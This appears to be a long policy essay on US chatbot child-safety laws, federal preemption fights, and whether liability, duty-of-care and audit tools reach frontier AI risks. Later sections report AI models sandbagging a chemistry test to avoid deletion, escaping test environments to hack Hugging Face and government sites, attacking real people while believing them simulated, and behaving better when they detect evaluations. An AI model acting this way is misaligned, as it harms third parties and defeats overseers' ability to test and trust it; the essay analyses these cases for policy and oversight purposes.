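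Industry critics also commonly write model bills. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* would treat chatbots as products and make companies liable for injuries, as the maker of a faulty airbag would be. The argument against Google therefore depends more on what the wording exempted than on whether Google supplied it.

### The parents who opposed Colorado's bill

Cynthia Montoya's daughter Juliana began using Character.AI's chatbots at 13 and died by suicide in November 2023. According to NPR, Montoya says the chatbots started sexual conversations with Juliana and that Juliana asked them to stop. Montoya later approached Colorado lawmakers to help design a law.

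She testified against the bill when it came before a House committee on March 26, 2026, as did Mandi Furniss, another mother who campaigns on chatbots, and the National Parents Union. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026) lists the Colorado PTA among the supporters. Jai Jaisimha's Transparency Coalition also supported the bill, although he had criticized provisions of this kind. Children's advocates were divided over whether to accept a weak bill and improve it or hold out for a better one.

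Legislators improved the bill on at least one point before enacting it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) requires companies to estimate the ages of people who use a chatbot without an account, as well as account holders. It also bans points and rewards that encourage minors to keep chatting, and requires measures against statements that simulate emotional dependence.

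Some laws in this group also define chatbots broadly. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, puts Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska among the states with the widest definitions. Their laws cover conversational AI services open to the general public, whereas Oregon's covers systems designed to simulate a relationship. A company therefore can't avoid a law like Colorado's by arguing that it never meant its chatbot to be a companion. But a broad definition achieves little if the law exempts the products that most teenagers use.

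The evidence that Google influenced these bills is good, but the evidence that it wrote all six is much weaker. The exemption for embedded chatbots is hard to justify as child protection. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who opposed Hawaii's bill, was more concerned that legislators would "feel like they did their job" while children remained unprotected.

### Overriding state laws, except for children

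Companies that dislike a state law can also ask Congress to preempt it, or override it with federal law. Congress can set a federal floor, which is a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a federal ceiling, which prevents states from going further. It can impose a ceiling without setting any standard of its own.

The proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws was close to a ceiling of the second kind. It reached the Senate in June 2025, while California was debating SB 243. Padilla told Axios (*California AI bill advances as moratorium looms*, 2025) that passing the ban would be about the most "irresponsible or stupid" step Congress could take. The conflict between the ban and the bill gave people who cared about chatbots a direct stake in what had seemed a dispute about federalism.

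Supporters of the ban tried to remove that interest. Senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter, five-year version with an exception for laws on children's online safety. The exception applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics feared that companies would use those words against almost any chatbot law. Blackburn withdrew her support, saying that Congress should not block the states before passing protections such as KOSA. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

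By August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). A president can't override state laws alone, so President Trump issued an executive order in December that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and asked officials to recommend a federal law that would override them. The recommendation was to exempt state child safety laws, but this exemption did not apply to the lawsuits, so the Justice Department could still challenge California's chatbot rules.

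### Why the carve-out matters for frontier models

A carve-out for child safety would not protect a law about catastrophic risk from an override of state AI laws. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires their developers to publish how they manage severe dangers, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not distinguish between children and adults, because dangers such as biological weapons threaten both. The table shows how an override with such a carve-out would probably apply to several kinds of state law.

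| State law | Connection with child safety | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law, California | Written for minors | Survives |
| New York's companion law | Protects everyone, including minors | Unclear |
| California's frontier model law | None specific to minors | Overridden |
| Ordinary product liability law | General law that families of any age use | Depends on whether the override covers general laws |

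New York's law is a hard case because its suicide protocol protects adults as well as minors. A court could preserve the whole law, preserve it only for minors, or decide that it is not a child safety law. This uncertainty gives states a reason to limit future chatbot laws to minors, although many of the people suing OpenAI are adults.

The carve-out also changes who has a reason to oppose the override. In an example with invented numbers, 45 of 100 senators support an override in any form, 25 support it only if state child safety laws survive, and 30 oppose it altogether. Adding the carve-out raises support from 45 votes to 70, more than the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Even if those 25 senators had no opinion about frontier models, their votes would be enough to end California's rules on them.

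Some congressional drafts would affect frontier laws even more directly. In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Rules on how a developer manages a model's dangers fit the category of "AI development" better than rules on what a chatbot may say to a child. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also override state AI laws but would give the federal government powers over unsafe models in return.

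### The White House offer

The clearest example of issue linkage came the same June, when the White House negotiated with senators over a package that would block state AI regulation for three years and, in exchange, pass three popular measures (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). The measures were KOSA, a federal age verification requirement, and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness. Blackburn, who led work on the text, had said in 2025 that protections such as KOSA had to come before any block on state laws. The package would deliver both at once.

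Some parts of the package belong together. If Congress sets national rules for children on social media, companies can reasonably ask not to face 50 more sets of rules on the same subject. But KOSA contains little about how a developer should guard against a model that could help with a cyberattack. Blocking state laws on that danger in return for KOSA gives up protection against one risk to gain protection against another. KOSA's obstacle had also been the House. The Senate had passed it almost unanimously in 2024, so it hardly needed to be paired with an unpopular measure to pass there.

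Free speech groups had different objections, mainly to the online safety measures themselves. Combining measures in one package can add opponents as well as supporters, because anyone who dislikes one part has a reason to oppose the whole.

### The House package of June 29

The House soon showed that it could pass a children's package without overriding state AI laws. On June 29 it passed the KIDS Act, H.R. 7757, by 267 votes to 117, 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority required under a fast-track procedure. The package would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, restrict disappearing messages for minors and require age verification for pornography, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026).

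Republican and Democratic leaders of the Energy and Commerce Committee had negotiated the text after an earlier version advanced on party lines. They left out any override of state AI laws, but also KOSA's duty of care. Senators Maria Cantwell and Richard Blumenthal urged House members to reject the package. Cantwell called it "bad legislation with a good title" because it used KOSA's name without its central obligation.

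Forty state attorneys general had objected to an earlier House bill, H.R. 6484, in February. In a letter published by the National Association of Attorneys General, they supported the Senate's KOSA and criticized the House version for overriding state laws and omitting a duty of care. The House bill relied on companies to maintain "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures", which the attorneys general considered too close to self-regulation.

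The final package was supposed to answer the first of those objections by creating a federal floor. A coalition of 44 attorneys general still warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger protections, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited their warning when she voted against it. The package could both set a floor and limit the states, because courts would have to decide which state laws counted as stronger. Requiring a reminder every hour is plainly stronger than requiring one every three hours, but a limit on how long a child can chat is harder to compare with a federal rule that only requires disclosure. A company would have good reason to ask a court to decide which is stronger.

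In *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety*, written for the conservative Daily Signal, Miller (2026) observed that the debate was about more than child safety. In both parties, some members cared mainly about states' powers and others about privacy or the duty of care, and a vote on the package forced them to rank those concerns.

By early December 2026 the Senate had not passed the package, and Congress had not overridden state AI laws. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this could bring a federal standard without ending the variety of state laws. Trump could still veto such a standard. Six months after his executive order, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*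 (2026).

### Did the parents protect frontier laws too?

Advocates of frontier regulation have reason to fear a separate deal for children, but they have also benefited from bereaved parents' opposition to a ban on all state AI laws. The ban, which the Senate removed in July 2025, would probably have covered California's frontier law, which Newsom signed that September. The parents had no particular interest in biological weapons, but their opposition helped keep it possible for states to regulate that risk too.

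The failed bargain between Cruz and Blackburn supports this argument. Campaigners did not trust the carve-out for children that it offered. Parents continued to oppose broad preemption even after the December 2025 executive order included a promise not to recommend overriding child safety laws. As long as they distrust such promises, a carve-out won't win over as many senators as the invented example assumes.

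But their influence is hard to separate from everyone else's. Governors and attorneys general wanted to keep their own powers, and musicians wanted to protect state laws against imitating their voices. Tech Oversight's 2025 newsletter *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill* covered both the revolt among conservatives and the progress of SB 243. The 99–1 vote exaggerates the strength of the opposition, because once Blackburn had abandoned the compromise, the ban's remaining supporters had little reason to vote for a measure that was going to fail.

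The alliance would face a harder test if Congress offered a clearly worded carve-out and a KOSA with a real duty of care. Parents who have campaigned for KOSA since 2022 would then have to decide whether to give it up to protect laws on frontier models. Nobody has yet made that offer in a form that could pass both chambers.

### Children's safety in election spending

Companies and their opponents have also spent on elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It wants a national framework in place of varying state laws. Conservative groups formed the Alliance for a Better Future partly in response.

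Meta used children's safety more directly. In September 2025 it announced the American Technology Excellence Project, a super PAC for state elections. Meta said the committee would support candidates who favoured American leadership in technology and parental control over how children use apps and AI. Many parents want more of this control. It also requires the least of companies, because children get little protection if their parents never open the settings.

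The same disagreement divides the federal chatbot bills. Cruz, who had championed the ban on state AI laws, introduced the CHATBOT Act with Senator Brian Schatz in April 2026, days before Megan Garcia and other parents wrote to Senate leaders in support of the stricter GUARD Act, according to Axios. A candidate who supports parental controls could meet Meta's test while opposing nearly everything those parents wanted.

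People who favour AI regulation have also tried to use the child safety cause. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, founded the Public First network to support candidates who want safeguards on AI, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. One of its first advertising campaigns backed Blackburn, a co-author of KOSA who was running for governor of Tennessee. Four months later she was writing the package that would block state AI laws for three years. Donors could infer little from her record on children's safety about how she would treat state rules on frontier models.

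## Which AI risks these legal tools reach

If Congress overrides state AI laws but exempts those that protect children, the states will have to rely on those laws to address other AI dangers too. The campaign against social media supplied five main tools: injury lawsuits, a statutory duty of care, disclosure rules, age limits and audits. Four cases show how far these tools extend.

- A chatbot agrees with a 45-year-old man's delusion that his neighbours are poisoning him.
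- A model helps someone build a biological weapon.
- An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, breaks into another organization's computers while its developer is testing it. Several companies had disclosed such incidents by September 2026.
- A model behaves better when it suspects an evaluation, so its test results make it look safer than it is.

The table applies each tool as American law and the main child safety bills defined it in early December 2026.

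| Tool | Adult's delusion | Help with a weapon | Break-in during testing | Better behaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury lawsuit | Yes, if the family can prove causation | Only after an attack, and the company may be unable to pay | Possibly, if the owner of the computers sues | Not until someone is hurt |
| Duty of care (KOSA and similar bills) | No, it protects minors | No | No, because it covers services that minors use | No |
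| Chatbot disclosure | Barely, since he knows it is a machine | No | No | No |
| Age limit | No | No, unless the builder is a minor | No | No |
| Child safety audit | Only if a fix for children also helps adults | No | No | No, and it may mislead the auditor |

### The adult with a delusion

Product liability law fits the deluded man's case because he is an injured customer and the company supplied the product. His family could sue much as the Raines did, and his age would matter mainly when a jury divided the blame. They would still have to show that the chatbot helped cause his injury, which is difficult if he was already ill.

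The chatbot statutes would do little for him. Adam's Law protects only minors. New York's reminders that a chatbot is not human also cover adults, but he can know that and still believe its statements about his neighbours.

The children's rules might also help adults, depending on how companies comply. A company usually serves the same trained model to everyone, so if it trains the model to agree less with teenagers' false beliefs, that will change the answers adults get too. But it could instead give the model stricter instructions only for accounts that seem to belong to minors. That would be cheaper, and adults who like the flattery would have no reason to leave.

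### What carries over

Campaigners against social media argued that a company's commercial interests can conflict with its users' safety, and events at frontier AI developers support that argument. According to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI employees had warned of poor supervision during model tests, but executives brushed the warnings aside to avoid delaying releases. OpenAI had also overruled its expert testers before the GPT-4o update. Developers do sometimes put safety ahead of commercial interests, however. In late September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and decided not to release a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

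The campaign also made people familiar with harm that nobody intended. A feed can fill with diet videos because the ranking system scores them highly, and an AI agent can break into a server because the server holds information it needs for its task. Laws that require proof of intent work badly in both cases. Negligence law works better because a plaintiff has to prove carelessness rather than intent.

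Lawyers in the suicide cases examined months of conversation, an approach that is also useful for AI risks that don't involve children. Jiao and colleagues note that a chatbot relationship can end in a death without any single reply crossing a safety threshold. A test that scores one reply at a time will miss the problem, so they recommend evaluating whole sessions. Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on, much as the models in the SPINE study gradually began agreeing with false beliefs. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of its safety training could degrade in long exchanges. Agents may work for days, so a monitor that checks each command separately could similarly miss an attack made up of harmless-looking steps.

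Companies should test before release, and outsiders should check the results, because existing safeguards may not work. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the best moderation system missed about one in three risky exchanges between young people and chatbots. By September 2026, outside checking had become official policy for frontier models, at least on paper. Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for certifying independent AI evaluators. On September 29, the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that promised external auditors and an independent committee to review their findings. Child safety campaigners deserve little credit for these measures, since SB 1047, the frontier bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, already included yearly outside audits.

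### Who pays for a catastrophe?

An age limit doesn't change what a model can do. It may stop a 15-year-old from asking about viruses, but anyone capable of building a biological weapon is probably an adult. The best argument for age checks here is that companies could turn them into identity checks and reserve some kinds of help for vetted biologists. California's age signal wouldn't help with this, because it is designed to share only the user's age range with an app.

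The duty of care is easier to adapt. KOSA's version covered harm to minors from services they use, but legislators could write a duty that also protects people who don't use the service. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of their models causing or enabling mass casualties or other very large harms.

Injury lawsuits require a victim and a defendant who can pay. Nobody can sue over a weapon built with AI help until it hurts someone. The families then have to trace the weapon to a particular model and overcome the argument that the attacker's crime was the real cause. OpenAI is already making a similar argument about the shooting at Florida State University. If the attacker used a free model from a small developer, the families may have no defendant who can pay.

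Even a rich company could not pay for the damage from a pandemic. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend $20 million a year on a precaution that eliminated the danger.

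Gabriel Weil, a law professor, gives the most detailed reply to this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He would make developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and would use punitive damages to cover the part of the risk that no company could pay for. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, he explains that courts could award those damages after a "near miss", a smaller accident that arises from the same danger and causes harm the company can afford to pay for.

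In the example, the company does not pay for $990 million of expected harm a year, so punitive damages have to cover that sum. Their size depends on how often smaller accidents happen.

| Yearly chance of a smaller accident | Punitive damages needed for each one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $9.9 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $99 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $990 billion |

If smaller accidents are common, the company can pay damages and has a strong reason to be careful, but if they are rare, a single award would have to be almost as large as the company's entire value, or many times larger. Weil accepts that liability works poorly for dangers that give no warning and can't hold a company responsible for pushing its competitors to hurry.

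A company that expects enormous damages for small accidents will work hard to prevent those accidents, but this may not make a catastrophe any less likely. Weil concedes this in a reply to a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and calls it a Goodhart problem. He proposes that the damages formula give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are correlated, so that a company would pay more for an accident whose causes could also produce a catastrophe. This makes sense in theory, but a court would have to estimate that correlation, and nobody can do so with much confidence.

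Compulsory insurance would make AI developers pay some of the cost of an accident before it happens. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) reports that Weil proposes requiring more coverage as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. Insurers would have a reason to inspect developers and charge more for risky practices. Weil and Arnold (2025) add in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that doesn't have to pay for harm has nothing to insure against. Insurers can also go bankrupt, and none could cover a $10 trillion loss.

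Weil's theory resembles Matthew Bergman's original case for suing social media companies. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil defends it against Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulators take over. Weil has a good case for ordinary accidents, because the developer usually knows more than a regulator about which precautions work. But his opponents have the better argument when it comes to a weapon that could kill millions, because the law needs to take effect before there are any victims.

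### Harm before there is a product

Neither the audit in Adam's Law nor KOSA's duty of care applies to a model that only its developer has used, a gap that became hard to ignore in 2026.

In July OpenAI disclosed that an AI system had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. On September 25 OpenAI said its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. It had found no sign that they reached non-public information on the Securities and Exchange Commission's sites, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026). But Transluce, an independent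 research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. The UK's AI Security Institute noted in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

A break-in of this kind has an identifiable victim and a wealthy defendant, but the theory from Garcia's case fits it badly. Strict product liability generally applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and the developer had not yet released these models. Courts also often reject negligence claims over purely financial losses. The main federal hacking law punishes people who enter a computer "knowingly", and Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company that built it.

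Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compared the developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. This may be harsher than he meant, because American courts generally hold a tiger's owner liable even if the cage was locked. Weil's strict liability proposal would treat the makers of dangerous models in roughly the same way.

Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A nonprofit relied on this rule when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on September 29. The suit's central claim is that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to stop them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The rule removes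 one defense, but the plaintiff must still prove everything else the law requires. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best argument against the claim that the inherited legal tools don't cover training and internal use. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, legal theories that states and school districts had also used against social media companies. Neither theory requires an injured user. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards while training and experimenting with its models, although it had told the public that it strictly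 controlled these sessions. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. According to *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026), the state counts more than 80 escapes from containment. No court has tested any of these claims yet.

Older, more general laws regulate more of how AI companies develop models than the new chatbot statutes do, but they still apply mostly after harm has occurred. Florida wants a court to go further and bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A judge who granted that request would have to decide which guardrails were good enough, with little technical help.

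Legislators could instead regulate development directly. SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to have a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. California's 2025 frontier law is weaker but covers internal use, because large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. But as enacted, the law counted a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it caused death or injury, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not be reportable as a loss of control.

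### Models that can tell when someone is testing them

An audit assumes that a product behaves the same way in a test as it does with customers. A car's brakes work the same way whoever is driving, but a language model may pick up clues that a scenario is artificial and change its behaviour. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness".

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes two kinds of test that this can spoil. Some measure what a model can do, such as answer questions about making biological agents, and others measure what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives its developer. In a capability test from 2025, OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that the developer would delete models with high scores on a chemistry test. It worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed. An auditor who saw only the score would have concluded that the model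 was bad at chemistry.

Recent models are fairly good at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from evaluations and from ordinary use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The study shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but not that they behave differently as a result.

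Evidence is mixed on whether AI models behave more safely when they suspect a test. In simulated robot tasks, *SayDo* (2026) found that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Two other models showed a similar pattern. This comparison can't establish cause, because an obviously staged hazard might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that the right answer in a test might be to refuse, but it still carried out the dangerous instruction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

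Better evidence comes from experiments that change a model's internal workings. When Anthropic suppressed signs of suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some tests, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). Anthropic also inspected the internals of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, during automated audits and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the online post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not report whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. An auditor would need both facts to correct the results.

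A model can also behave worse when it suspects that its situation isn't real. During a British government evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated replications the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes the situation is unreal.

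Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 5% of real conversations but in only 1% of the tests it recognizes as tests, and it recognizes 80% of tests. An auditor would measure a failure rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%, about a third of the true rate. Running thousands more tests would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Auditors can't rely on discarding tests in which the model says it suspects it is being tested, because it may not say so. O'Brien cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognized evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. The same problem could affect child safety tests in which an adult poses as a 13-year-old, although these studies did not examine that. For children's products, auditors could reasonably study a sample of real conversations instead, with strict privacy protections. They can't do the same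 for a biological attack, because they need to detect the danger before anyone attempts one.

The most convincing reply is to give auditors of frontier models much deeper access. O'Brien recommends letting outside evaluators examine a model's internals, information about its training data and the company's own test results, and also recommends stronger monitoring after release. An evaluator with access to the internals could suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changed. Adam's Law gives auditors a right to relevant documents, which is much weaker access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded access for outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match it, but neither promise is a legal duty.

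An auditor with good access may still be unable to reach a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test. A legislature that extends audits to frontier models should allow for inconclusive results and decide whether the company may release the model anyway.

Testing AI systems for dangerous abilities also carries risks that chatting with a homework chatbot does not. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its own incident. The institute resumed most of its testing only after restricting agents' internet access and starting to monitor them in real time. An auditing firm running similar tests would need the same precautions.

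## Whether child safety crowds out or reinforces concern about advanced AI

An auditor who tests whether a model can break into computer networks needs different skills and precautions from one who poses as a 13-year-old. Governments and donors could fund both kinds of work, or fund only one and feel they had dealt with AI safety.

Work on children's safety could crowd out concern about advanced AI by taking attention, legislative effort or resources that would otherwise have gone to advanced AI, or reinforce that concern by bringing it more of them. The two issues could also develop separately, each with its own experts, laws and regulators, and have little effect on each other.

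All three definitions depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Growth in coverage of both subjects therefore doesn't show whether child safety crowded out or reinforced concern about advanced AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newspapers run 200 stories about children and chatbots and 100 about loss of control one year, then 400 and 300 the next. If they would have run 350 stories about loss of control that second year if no parent had ever sued, child safety crowded out 50 of them. If they would have run 250, it added 50.

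Child safety could affect concern about advanced AI through four channels.

| Channel | Crowding out | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | People who worry about children and chatbots think less about losing control of AI | Stories about children make people take other AI dangers more seriously |
| Legislative time | A committee postpones a frontier bill to work on a children's bill | Legislators who learn about AI from children's bills go on to write frontier bills |
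| Money and staff | Donors and groups move people from frontier risk to children | Children's groups contribute lawyers and supporters |
| Legal form | Early laws define AI harm as harm to a young user, and later laws copy them | Early laws create audits or duties that legislators later extend |

### The arguments

The case for crowding out has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Voters and legislators can deal seriously with only a few AI issues at a time.
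2. Harm to children is easier to understand than frontier risk, and laws against it are more popular.
3. Once legislators have passed a law on children and chatbots, they feel less pressure to act on AI again.
4. Frontier risk will therefore get less attention than it would have had without the children's campaign.

The second premise is almost certainly true. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, written in late 2025, cites a finding that 90% of Americans wanted Congress to prioritize protecting children from AI over growth in the technology sector. The third premise is plausible, and Sam Hiner feared something similar about Hawaii's chatbot bill. But the argument would fail if legislatures that passed child safety laws later passed frontier AI laws at least as often as similar legislatures that had not.

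Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024, told Transformer he was glad that policymakers took child safety seriously but feared "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". He would prefer federal requirements for transparency and audits at frontier companies, with risks to children handled inside that framework. He objects to states starting with child safety because rules on romantic role-play and break reminders are hard to extend to the risk of biological weapons.

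Supporters of reinforcement start from how people come to care about AI.

1. Many people first see AI as dangerous because of harm close to home.
2. Having accepted one danger, they are readier to accept others and to support regulation.
3. Campaigners and legislators turn that support into rules that cover more than children.
4. The children's campaign therefore leads to more protection against frontier risk.

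Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, makes a modest version of this argument. He told Transformer that concern for children "has caused safety to become a conversation in AI", where the main topic had previously been how to beat China. He also preferred the original version of AB 1064, which included safety audits, and thought broad testing for harm would benefit more than just children. Sonia Livingstone agreed that adults would benefit from rules against manipulation because they are vulnerable to it too.

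The third premise is the weakest. Adam's Law protects only minors, and its auditors don't have to examine whether a model could help with a cyberattack. The argument would be wrong if stories about children didn't make people more worried about other AI dangers, or if the resulting laws continued to protect only young users.

Child safety and advanced AI would separate as policy fields if they had little in common in practice. Understanding lonely teenagers takes different expertise from assessing whether a model can design a virus. Each field would then get its own specialists and regulator, as medicines and car seats have. Evidence against separation would be legislators, lawyers or groups who keep working on both, or one field's bills repeatedly delaying the other's.

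Few AI safety writers seem to have warned against an alliance with child safety groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer of a different worry, that many people in the AI safety movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies". Working with parents who are suing those companies might reduce that risk. The online essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues more generally that people should presume it false that one worry about AI distracts from another, though it grants that this sometimes happens.

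The older and better-known complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks that complaint into steps and questions each one. For example, critics say that talk of extinction increased investment in AI, but ChatGPT may have caused both. The same caution applies to child safety. A product that millions of teenagers use and that rapidly becomes more capable will produce both lawsuits by parents and warnings about loss of control, even if neither influences the other.

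### Is public attention limited?

In 1992 the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu proposed that public attention is a zero-sum game, in which one issue can gain only what others lose. He tested the idea on the Gulf War, the recession and the federal budget deficit, which competed for Americans' attention around 1990 and 1991.

Such research is difficult partly because of how pollsters measure attention. A common survey question asks people to name the most important problem facing the country. If each person names one, the answers must add up to 100%, so one issue's share can rise only if another's falls, even if nobody has stopped caring about anything. Later work also found that issues compete less uniformly than a strict zero-sum theory implies. Hans-Bernd Brosius and Hans Mathias Kepplinger, who studied German television in the 1980s, concluded in 1995 that some issues pushed others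 aside while many did not compete at all.

Even if Zhu was right, children's safety and frontier risk may not compete with each other. Voters may think of "AI" as one issue. A story about a chatbot and a suicide could then draw attention to AI as a whole at the expense of crime or taxes, and frontier risk might get more attention as a result.

People can also pay less attention to a risk without worrying less about it. Matthew Sisco and colleagues reported in 2023 that people paid less attention to climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic but did not become less worried about it. Similarly, someone who spends an evening reading about Adam Raine has less time to read about rogue AI agents but may be just as worried about them.

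The best experiments on AI come from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The researchers then measured their concern about different kinds of harm.

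People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. The samples were large enough to detect a substantial distraction effect. An experiment comparing two groups of 1,000 people, for instance, will usually detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Hoes said in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

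These experiments tested whether stories about extinction displace concern about present harms, but not whether stories about harm to children displace concern about extinction, which is the question here. The results could easily differ. Concern about present harms was already strong, so a few headlines may not have been able to weaken it. Concern about extinction is weaker and might be easier to displace or increase. Researchers could test this by showing some participants reports of teenagers' deaths and then asking all participants about loss of control of AI, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

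The participants were also individuals reading headlines, who could call any number of dangers worrying, while a Senate committee has time for only some of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing the right direction. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raised concern about AI. This supports the first premise of the reinforcement argument more strongly than the second, because someone can become more worried about AI in general without thinking any more about biological weapons. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic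 Foundation, which has a practical interest in finding messages that work.

Many voters hold both concerns. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73% supported protecting children and 69% supported prohibiting superintelligence. These figures add up to 142%, so at least 42% of voters must have supported both, including at least six in ten of those who favoured the prohibition. This overlap can't show that one concern led to the other.

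### California passed both

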